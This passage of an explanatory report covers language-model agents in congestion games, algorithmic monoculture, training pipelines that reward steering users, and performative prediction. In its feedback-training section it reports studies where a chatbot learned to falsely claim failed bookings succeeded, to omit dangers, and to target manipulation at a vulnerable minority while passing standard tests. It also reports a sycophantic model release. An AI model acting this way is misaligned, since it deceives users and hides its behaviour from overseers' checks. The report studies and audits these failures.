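20 + 80 × n/N minutes.

An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and a road that everyone takes needs 100. If a share p of the drivers take one road, the average over all drivers is

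p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

The even split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum. Unlike Braess's network, this game has no conflict between what is best for each driver and what is best for the group.

In each run, 50 agents started on random roads and then chose a road each day through day 60. Each choice was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off, so the model didn't work through the problem before answering. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own roads and travel times from the last five days, the day's broadcast, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers ran the game ten times with each of four broadcasts.

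| Broadcast | Average minutes | Agents changing road each day | Agents choosing yesterday's emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's time on each road | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | 7% | 4% |

The first and last rows have almost the same average time, but the agents behaved in opposite ways. In one run with no broadcast, the agents split 21 to 29 by chance, then 29 to 21 the next day. Then all 29 agents on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road. After that, nearly everyone changed roads every day. With the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road every day, while the tip was always for the other one.

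If every agent had flipped a coin, the expected average would have been 60.8 minutes, which is better than with any of the broadcasts.

### Why the crowded road stays crowded

Suppose 47 agents are on the crowded road and 3 are on the other. The crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If only one agent switched, the other road would have 4 agents and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. That agent would save 68.8 minutes, so this pattern isn't a user equilibrium, however long it lasts.

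The pattern lasts because all 50 agents receive the same warning that drivers will move to the emptier road, and nearly all of them respond by staying put. That would be sensible if only one agent received the warning and the others did move. But since nearly all stay put, the predicted move never happens. The same road is still emptier the next day, and the agents receive the same message again.

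The agents didn't correct their choices with experience. In a version with 20 agents, they switched after a slow trip only 3% of the time, and the few that had a fast trip went back to the crowded road the next day. Ezaki and colleagues extended the ten runs with the warning to 100 days, and none escaped. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons fit this explanation, though a model's stated reason may not describe how it reached its choice.

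Changing the message immediately changed which road the agents chose. When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with yesterday's times on day 31, at least 96% of the agents took the emptier road, so the jam moved there. Average times then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes over days 36 to 50. When the researchers instead replaced yesterday's times with the tip and warning, no agent took the recommended road on day 31, and average times rose to between 91 and 96 minutes.

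### Other models, settings and wordings

The warning did less damage with most other models and settings, but some of them shared the roads badly even without it. The figures below are averages over five runs, in minutes.

| Agents | Tip | Tip plus warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
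| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Reasoning reduced the harm from the warning for GPT-5.4 mini but increased it for GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. With Luna, the tip alone jammed one road in every run. A developer who tested the tip on GPT-5.4 mini and then upgraded to Luna at its default setting would have seen travel time rise from about 65 minutes to 92 with the same message.

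For Claude and Gemini, a small change in the average time hides a larger change in behavior. Let f be the share of agents that take yesterday's emptier road. The average time over a run is then

60 + 160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f].

The first term in the brackets measures a consistent tendency to favour or avoid that road, and the second measures how much the response varies from day to day. For Claude, the warning added 12.5 minutes by strengthening that tendency and removed 9.8 minutes by reducing the variation, for a net increase of only about 3 minutes.

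The average also depended on the wording. With GPT-5.4 mini, it was 95 minutes for one paraphrase of the warning, 83 for another, and almost 100 for a more emphatic version. Adding yesterday's times to the warning cut the average from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the tip raised it from 64 to 80.

Warning only a minority of the agents can help. In populations of 20, the researchers gave some agents the tip and warning and the rest yesterday's times. The average was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with 5 agents warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. When everyone sees yesterday's times, 69.5% of agents choose the emptier road, and when everyone gets the warning, 3.8% do. If those rates stayed the same in a mixed population, warning a share x of the agents would balance the roads when

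0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x = 0.5,

which gives an x of about 30%. The best results did come near that share, but they were a few minutes slower than this calculation predicts, since it ignores day-to-day variation.

The advantage of a stronger model may also disappear when other agents use it. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026), 11 agents repeatedly picked one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. A single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than ten running the weaker Flash-Lite. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the rest. This was a small pilot with noisy results.

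### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with people, in groups of 20 over 40 rounds. Twelve groups contained only people, who earned more when their own trips were shorter. The six groups that saw yesterday's times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes when they saw yesterday's times and 96 when they saw the tip and warning. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) likewise found that language-model agents sharing a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple baseline programs.

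The human groups probably did well because people had different habits. Some took the recommended road on most days and others mostly avoided it, so on average about half the group took it. Of 100 warned agents, 98 took it on fewer than 10% of days. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents, because only they were instructed to consider other drivers' reactions.

In another 24 groups, AI agents filled 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 seats, and everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

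| AI agents among the 20 | Group average (minutes) | People's average | Agents' average | People taking the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |

The agents almost never took the recommended road, so people increasingly took it. With 15 agents, the five people were too few to balance the roads. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents need 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people need 20 + 80 × 5/20 = 40 minutes. These times are close to the measured averages.

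People seem to have learned this from their own trips rather than by working out what the agents were doing. They switched roads 73% of the time after a slow trip and 22% of the time after a fast one. They were poor at guessing the share of players who were AI agents. In groups where it was 25%, their average guess was 63%.

With 15 agents, the group average was 71 minutes, but there was a gap of 37 minutes between people and agents. If this happened in a real service, people who delegated their choice would be worse off, and those who chose for themselves would benefit. The game can't show that deployed agents have this effect. The researchers also first filled the groups that needed more people, so some of the differences could be due to when participants arrived. Still, every group with 15 agents was less balanced than every group with 5 or 10.

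### Agents in Braess's network

On Braess's network, unlike on the two identical roads, agents can move closer to equilibrium while their trips get worse. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) ran 18 GPT-4o agents for 40 rounds on a version that other researchers had tested with 18 people. Without a link between the two routes, each driver's travel cost is 210 + 10n, where n is the number of drivers on the same route, so an even split gives everyone a cost of 300. With a free link, all 18 drivers take it at equilibrium, and each driver's cost rises to 10 × 18 + 10 × 18 = 360.

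The researchers described the game's history to the agents in eight ways. The average number of agents who took the link ranged from 4.7 to 17.7 depending on the description, compared with 14.8 people in the earlier experiment. It was highest when each agent received a short summary of its own choices and its *regret*, meaning how much it would have saved on the best available route. It was lowest when each agent received a full transcript that included everyone's choices and the agent's own payoffs.

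Goodyear and colleagues judge agents by how close they come to the equilibrium. Summaries brought the agents closer to it on both networks, which left them better off on the network without the link but generally worse off on the one with it. Travel cost is a better measure for an adviser whose users want short trips.

Averages over many rounds can also mislead. Without the link, agents that received full transcripts averaged about nine per route, the same as at equilibrium. But in a given round, only about 15% of them were on the less crowded route, because the crowd kept switching routes.

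### When firms share one algorithm

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this reliance can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgments it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox.

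In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second on that list. The firm that hires second then does better with a fresh ranking than with the runner-up on a shared one.
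- The firm that hires second gets a better candidate on average if the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

Suppose a firm's rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human evaluator, the firm does better with its own evaluator, by the first condition. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better with the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the two options are equally good. By the second condition, a firm with a human evaluator would do better still if its rival used one too, so both firms would make better hires with two human evaluators than with a shared algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had each used a human evaluator.

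The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one example it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average quality of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference if separate ones would be equally accurate. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better using its rival's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own.

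In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms each use an AI agent to assess job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent reads either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. When the agents read different kinds of document, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% when both read the same kind.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the theory with real résumés. They had 20 language models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated a market in which firms hired on these ratings. They used human ratings to measure applicants' quality. As the theory predicts, firms that used language models were least successful at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model. But they did best when they chose from different companies' latest models. Although these models' errors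 were more alike than those of models picked at random, their greater accuracy mattered more.

How sharing a model affects applicants depends on how the market works. If 20 firms rank the same applicants and each interviews its top quarter, one shared ranking leaves 75% of applicants with no interview, while unrelated rankings leave out 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. In a simulation where the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got no interview. In a second simulation, each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could take only one job. There, hired applicants got jobs they liked better when the firms shared a model, because an applicant whom one firm liked was popular with the others too and could choose between offers.

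Researchers disagree about how much harm monoculture does. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) attributes unequal rates of exclusion from hiring to biases that language models share. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using a single algorithm raises the risk that an applicant is rejected by every employer. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave.

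### A test for populations

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed benchmark doesn't respond to the system being tested, and calls for tests against parties that adapt. The experiments above suggest the following procedure for testing an adviser whose users share something limited, such as roads, appointments or charging points.

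1. Work out reference values before running any agents. For the two roads, these are the best possible average (60 minutes), the expected average if everyone flips a coin (60 + 40/N minutes), and the result without the adviser. If the adviser does worse than coin flips, its users are choosing too much alike.

2. Run whole populations with the prompt and settings that the product will use, for long enough to see whether the pattern settles. Repeat this from several starting points, and count each run as one observation because the agents in a run affect one another. Ten runs of 50 agents provide 10 observations, not 500.

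3. Change one part of the message at a time, such as the numbers, the recommendation or the forecast of other people's reactions. Try several wordings of each, and vary how the prompt describes past results. Repeat the test whenever the model or its reasoning setting changes.

4. Vary the share of the population that receives the message, from one recipient to everyone. The drop in benefit per recipient is the cost of scale, which a test on a single user can't detect. Test mixtures of models as well, without assuming that different suppliers provide variety. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

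5. Add people, in several proportions. Give them the same instructions as the agents, and assign them to groups at random as they arrive. Language models prompted to act as people are a risky substitute, since the choices of the agents in Braess's network depended so heavily on how the prompt described the past.

6. Report results separately for people and agents, and for users who follow the advice and those who don't. Track these gaps over time as well as at the end. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated commuters who learn at different speeds and found that a new link can shorten the average trip while widening the gap between groups, because fast learners use it before the others adapt. Also report how much one user could save by ignoring the advice. In the jam with 47 agents on one road, that figure was 68.8 minutes,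 which would have exposed the failure even to a tester who didn't know the best possible average.

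## Finding out whether training rewards steering users

Tests on whole populations can show that an adviser changes its users, but not why. The change may be a side effect of the model fitting current data, or training may have selected the model because it changes people. A developer needs to know which, because a change that training rewards will probably grow as training methods improve.

### The same drift from two causes

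Suppose a recommender can show a new user item A or item B. Item A gets 0.6 clicks on average today and leaves the user's tastes alone, so tomorrow's recommendation also gets 0.6. Item B gets 0.5 today but changes the user's tastes so that tomorrow's recommendation gets 0.9. One-step training counts only today's clicks and favors A, by 0.6 to 0.5. Two-step training counts both days and favors B, by 1.4 to 1.2. If training discounts later clicks, B still wins as long as tomorrow's clicks count for more than a third as much as today's.

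One-step training can change users too. If B got 0.65 clicks today, one-step training would pick it, and the user's tastes would change in the same way. Someone who saw only the recommendations and the users couldn't tell which kind of training caused the change. The developer can find out by altering the users' later reactions in a simulation and training again. Suppose the clicks that follow B drop from 0.9 to 0.5. With the original figure for B's clicks today, two-step training now switches to A, by 1.2 to 1.0. With the figure of 0.65, one-step training still picks B. If the choice depends on what users do after the model has changed them, training is rewarding the change.

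Repeated risk minimization is one-step training in this sense, but it still raised defaults at the invented bank. Minimizing performative risk, by contrast, rewards a model for changing people in any way that lowers its loss.

### How an outer loop exposes the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the machine learning term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake. An incentive to cause a shift exists whenever the shift would improve measured performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not learn to cause the shift more often than by chance, even with unlimited data and capacity, and *revealed* otherwise.

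The researchers built two small "unit tests" to find out which training methods reveal the incentive. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its variance at the next step. A model fails the test if it makes this larger prediction, which adds about 0.25 to its squared error now but makes the next prediction easier.

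In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The agent is set to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect and get −½ per round, even though always cooperating would give it 0.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. Many runs failed once the researchers added *population-based training*, which tunes learners' settings by training several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts every learner's settings. Each learner was still trained to optimize only one step ahead. But population-based training compared learners on results that included the effects of their own earlier behavior, so it copied the ones whose earlier behavior had improved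 their later results. Larger populations and shorter intervals led to more failures.

A long horizon isn't necessary. Population-based training failed when it compared learners after every step, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated one step earlier and to be receiving the benefit. The same correlation affected Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, without any outer loop. Even when future rewards counted for nothing, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because it was mostly comparing cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, with defection after defection, worth −½.

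Krueger and his co-authors then simulated a news recommender. Showing a topic to one type of user made that type more interested in it, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. These rules guarantee some drift, so the ordinary recommenders also shifted their users. With population-based training, in which 20 learners were compared every 10 steps, accuracy rose faster and users' interests moved faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

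A more accurate recommender might shift users sooner even without an incentive to do so, so the fairest comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy. Apparently only the stronger learners could act on the incentive.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's influence goes to the next learner. It reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the ordinary level, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and comparisons at every step. It didn't work well in the news simulation, possibly because when all the learners push users in the same direction, each inherits users whom the others have already changed.

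### Why a shorter horizon is only a partial fix

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of influence that increases total reward only after several steps. A recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video scores −100 by Bob's original tastes, and each later one scores +100 by his new tastes. The total returns to zero after two steps and becomes positive at the third, so a recommender trained to maximize reward no more than one step ahead would not influence Bob in this way.

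But some harmful influence increases reward only over short horizons. The earlier example could include an item C, a clickbait headline that gets 0.7 clicks today and 0.3 tomorrow because the user feels cheated. One-step training would favor C over both A and B. Two-step training would reject it because its two-day total is only 1.0. Carroll and his co-authors note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

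### Assistants trained on user feedback

Users rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, whereas a click on a headline mostly reflects the user's state before reading the article. A thumbs-up can therefore reward a reply for changing the user's mood or opinion, even if training optimizes only for the rating of that one reply.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where this leads. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The training ran over several rounds, each using conversations with the latest version. In one setting the chatbot's booking tool failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher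 ratings later in the conversation, so the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. This is the two-step case within a conversation, although the researchers admit this setting is unrealistic.

In the most worrying result, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (flattering or agreeing with users whether or not they are right) showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

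The remedies had mixed results. Drawing up to 75% of the training data from safety datasets improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harm. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Training over as many as ten steps didn't clearly make things worse, but it was too unstable to show that long horizons are safe.

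Some real users also reward this kind of behavior. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Users who leave feedback may not be typical, but a developer would train on their ratings.

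Meta has trained its assistant on such signals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart, and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and too much weight on hearts led to replies that ended with "Bye! Sending Love!" Although each heart rates a single reply, the team had chosen hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts on a user's first day better predicted whether that user would still be active one to two weeks later.

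In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

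The selection step failed as well. In OpenAI's A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results, users liked the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports from interviews with employees that this version stood out among the candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers felt something was off, but the company launched it anyway.

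In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Counting return visits over a longer period wouldn't have helped, because the withdrawn version did well on those too.

### How much assistants change people

These incentives matter only if assistants can change their users, and recent experiments suggest that they can. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or to repair it. According to the study's 2025 preprint, they still trusted that AI more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.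 Ratings and return visits would therefore both favor the sycophantic version.

Confidence can rise without good reason too. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sets of numbers, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points when they worked with an unmodified GPT model. The paper argues that even a perfectly rational person would become overconfident if an assistant kept supplying examples that fit their guess. Disclosure doesn't seem to be enough to prevent such effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

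Longer trials show that the effect a developer finds depends on when they measure it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. By the end, those with a sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with a neutral AI, though they spent no less time with others. These differences are small, but in a separate study, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic AI after trying three styles.

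In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared AI models that sought a relationship with the user and models that avoided one. The relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher for engagement on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Over the same four weeks, users grew sadder about parting from these models and gained no measurable benefit to their mental or social health. A one-session test would overestimate how much people like such a model. A test that counted return visits might still favor it after users had come to like it less.

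### When changing a preference is help

A tutor or therapist who never changed what anyone wanted would be of little use, so a developer can't treat all influence as harm. Carroll and his co-authors describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. To decide what counts as helping her, the developer has to choose whose judgment to use. The paper compares eight training objectives, which give these main answers:

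| Whose judgment counts | Argument for it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | That person lives through the moment | Rewards turning people into users who are easier to please |
| The user at the end | Hindsight is better informed | Any influence that ends in approval passes |
| The user at the start | Later changes of mind earn nothing | Locks in early mistakes and can make the later user miserable |
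| The user as they would have become without the AI | Leaves room for natural growth | Gives no credit for improving on that, and is hard to estimate |
| An idealized user, for example one free of known biases | Uses the best judge available | Somebody else has to decide what the ideal is |
| Every version of the user, each of whom must do at least as well as without the AI | Harms no version | Often permits nothing except inaction |

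Carroll and his co-authors adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show the problem with judging by the user's starting wishes. A man wants above all to be a poet, even at the cost of his happiness, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his starting wishes pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Requiring every version of the user to agree is also difficult, as Bob's case shows. Before his conversion he wants no conspiracy videos, and afterwards he wants nothing else, so the only policy both versions would accept is to leave him alone.

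The scores alone don't show whether the influence helps Bob. If the videos were physiotherapy exercises that he hated at first and later valued, the scores could be identical, but most people would call the influence help.

Sharma and his co-authors propose judging interactions by the user's own deeper values. They count an interaction as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such regret is good evidence of harm, but its absence proves little, because a user whose values had fully changed under the AI's influence would have nothing to regret. Developers can also rarely tell a user's values from a chat log.

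Krueger and his co-authors suggest the more modest aim of removing the reward for changing people's preferences without adding a reward for keeping them fixed. People could then still change their minds in response to good arguments. This avoids choosing an ideal user, but it does nothing about harmful drift that happens by accident.

### Auditing a training pipeline

To find out whether a pipeline rewards steering, a developer has to list every step that affects which model users get, including steps that nobody calls training. For each step, the developer records whether the signal comes from people the model has already had a chance to influence, and how long it has had to influence them.

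| Step | Signal | Influence it can reward | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on paid raters | Rating of a reply | Persuading raters in general | Usually one reply |
| Training on users | Thumbs-up or heart | Pleasing this particular user | The conversation so far |
| Choosing which signal to train on | Its link to retention | Whatever goes with coming back | Up to two weeks in Meta's case |
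| Tuning settings or picking a saved version | Results from live users | Changes that the same version caused earlier | Time since it went live |
| A/B testing | Preference or return rate | Changes in users during the test | Length of the test |
| Release check | Predicted user reaction | The same as the signal it predicts | The same as that signal |

Paid raters also react after reading a reply, but the model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can't tailor its persuasion to that rater as it can to a user. Only outcomes that the model's output couldn't have affected are free of the problem, and the next section covers training on those.

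The longest horizon in the table matters even if every training run optimizes for only one step ahead. Suppose two candidate models happen to differ, with one recommending item A and the other item B. In a one-day A/B test, A scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.5. In a two-day test that keeps each user with the same model, B scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.2. A company that relies on the two-day test therefore releases the model that changes users, even though nobody trained it to do so.

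An A/B test is an outer loop like the one in population-based training, except that staff do the copying. Choosing between two candidates shapes a system's behavior far less than training on millions of ratings. But the effect adds up over successive releases, and the unit tests suggest that it grows with more candidates and more frequent comparisons. Moving users between candidates during a test would keep either one from getting the full benefit of its own influence, though the news simulation gives reason to doubt that this is enough.

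The developer can then run the entire pipeline, including the selection steps, in a simulation where steering users is known to increase reward. If the resulting model steers users, they can remove one signal at a time to find which step is responsible. They also need to check outputs by type of user and topic, because an average can hide the 2%. Anthropic's study of personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both exceptions among the topics.

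The audit should also cover business targets. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A target like that can influence which candidate model gets released even if no reward signal includes it.

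## Choosing what the adviser is trained to do

A developer who finds that a training pipeline rewards steering has to decide what it should reward instead. Accuracy is a less neutral choice than it seems, because it can mean several things once people act on predictions. A model can match what would happen without it, match the data its predictions help produce, or have the lowest loss after deployment. These goals lead to different forecasts even for a coin toss, and a goal based on people's welfare leads to yet another.

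### One coin under four objectives

The biased coin of Perdomo and colleagues from Section 1 makes the comparison easy. Take only the tosses that favour heads, with μ at 0.2 and the feedback coefficient b at 0.25 (Perdomo and colleagues write ε for it). Heads comes up 70% of the time if nobody makes a forecast, and otherwise

heads rate = 70% + 0.25 × (forecast − 50%).

The expected squared loss has two parts:

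loss = (forecast − heads rate)² + heads rate × (1 − heads rate).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the coin is, and it shrinks as the heads rate moves away from 50%.

| Objective | Forecast | Heads rate that follows | Loss from being wrong | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match what happens without a forecast | 70% | 75% | 0.003 | 0.188 | 0.190 |
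| Match the data the forecast produces (stable) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Lowest performative risk (optimal) | 90% | 80% | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| Fewest heads | 0% | 57.5% | 0.331 | 0.244 | 0.575 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The performatively optimal forecast is 10 points too high, which adds 0.010 to its loss. But it also raises the heads rate from 76.7% to 80%, which makes the coin more predictable and lowers the loss by 0.019. The overstatement grows quickly with b. When b is 0.3, the optimal forecast is 100%, although heads comes up only 85% of the time.

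For the last row, suppose that heads means a loan default and the developer wants as few defaults as possible. A forecast of 0% leads to the fewest defaults, but 57.5% of the borrowers still default. An objective based only on the outcome does not reward accurate forecasts.

### Minimizing performative risk in practice

To minimize performative risk, a developer has to know how people would respond to models that are not yet deployed.

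Miller and colleagues compare two ways of finding out. *Derivative-free* methods deploy slightly altered versions of the model, record the losses and move towards the versions that did better. They need no theory of how people respond, but they need a lot of data. The alternative is to estimate the distribution map and then optimize against the estimate. Miller and colleagues work this out for responses that shift the data in proportion to the model's parameters:

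1. Deploy many randomly chosen models and record the data that each one produces.
2. Use regression to estimate how far the data shift per unit of change in each parameter.
3. Deploy a model with all its parameters at zero, which causes no shift, and collect a set of baseline cases.
4. For each candidate model, shift the baseline cases by the estimated response. Choose the candidate with the lowest average loss on the shifted cases.

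Halving the extra loss the developer will tolerate doubles the data the two-stage method needs, but quadruples the data derivative-free methods need. The gap widens as the number of parameters grows. On the simulated lender from Section 2, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method was still improving after a million. Both were more accurate than retraining when feedback was weak. But the test favours the two-stage method, because the simulated applicants respond in exactly the way it assumes.

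For the coin, two test forecasts are enough. Forecasts of 60% and 90% lead to heads rates of 72.5% and 80%, so b is 7.5/30, or 0.25, and the calculated optimum is 90%. But a small error in b can change the calculated optimum considerably. If chance variation raised the estimate of b to 0.3, with the same average heads rate over the two tests, the calculated optimum would be 97%, while the calculated stable forecast would still be about 77%.

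The search is easier when the performative risk is convex, because it then has no local dips in which to get stuck. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining to converge, and if the data meet a condition they call *mixture dominance*. Roughly, a model halfway between two others must not produce harder data than an equal mixture of the data from those two. The coin meets this condition, since a forecast of 80% gives a heads rate exactly halfway between those for 70% and 90%. If m is the forecast's margin above 50%, the coin's performative risk is

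0.25 − 0.4m + (1 − 2b)m²,

which curves upwards only if b is below one half. The example in Section 3 where retraining finds the worst model shows that the limit can't be raised in general. Some problems are convex however strong the feedback is. One is predicting an election margin with squared loss, when the forecast shifts the average margin in proportion to the model's parameters.

Convexity makes the optimum easier to find but no more desirable. In another example from the same paper, the outcome always averages μ, but its spread grows with the prediction. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is half the prediction, the stable prediction is 10. The optimal prediction is 8, which is wrong about the average but makes outcomes less variable, lowering the expected squared error from 25 to 20. In a more extreme case, outcomes average whatever the model predicts and still vary more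 when the prediction is higher. Every model is then stable, and the optimal one, with the lowest performative risk, predicts zero for everybody, which would make every student fail if the outcomes were exam marks.

Performative risk is a sensible objective when the loss is a real cost and nobody relies on the number as information. A retailer that loses money on every unit it over- or under-orders might reasonably choose the forecasts that make demand easier to meet. The same reasoning doesn't justify a lender doing this when it tells applicants their chance of default, because they rely on that number as information.

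### Scoring rules that reward true forecasts

A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its real belief. Squared loss and the log loss used to train language models both give such rules. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the forecast does affect the outcome and the forecaster takes this into account. In the paper, a forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public.

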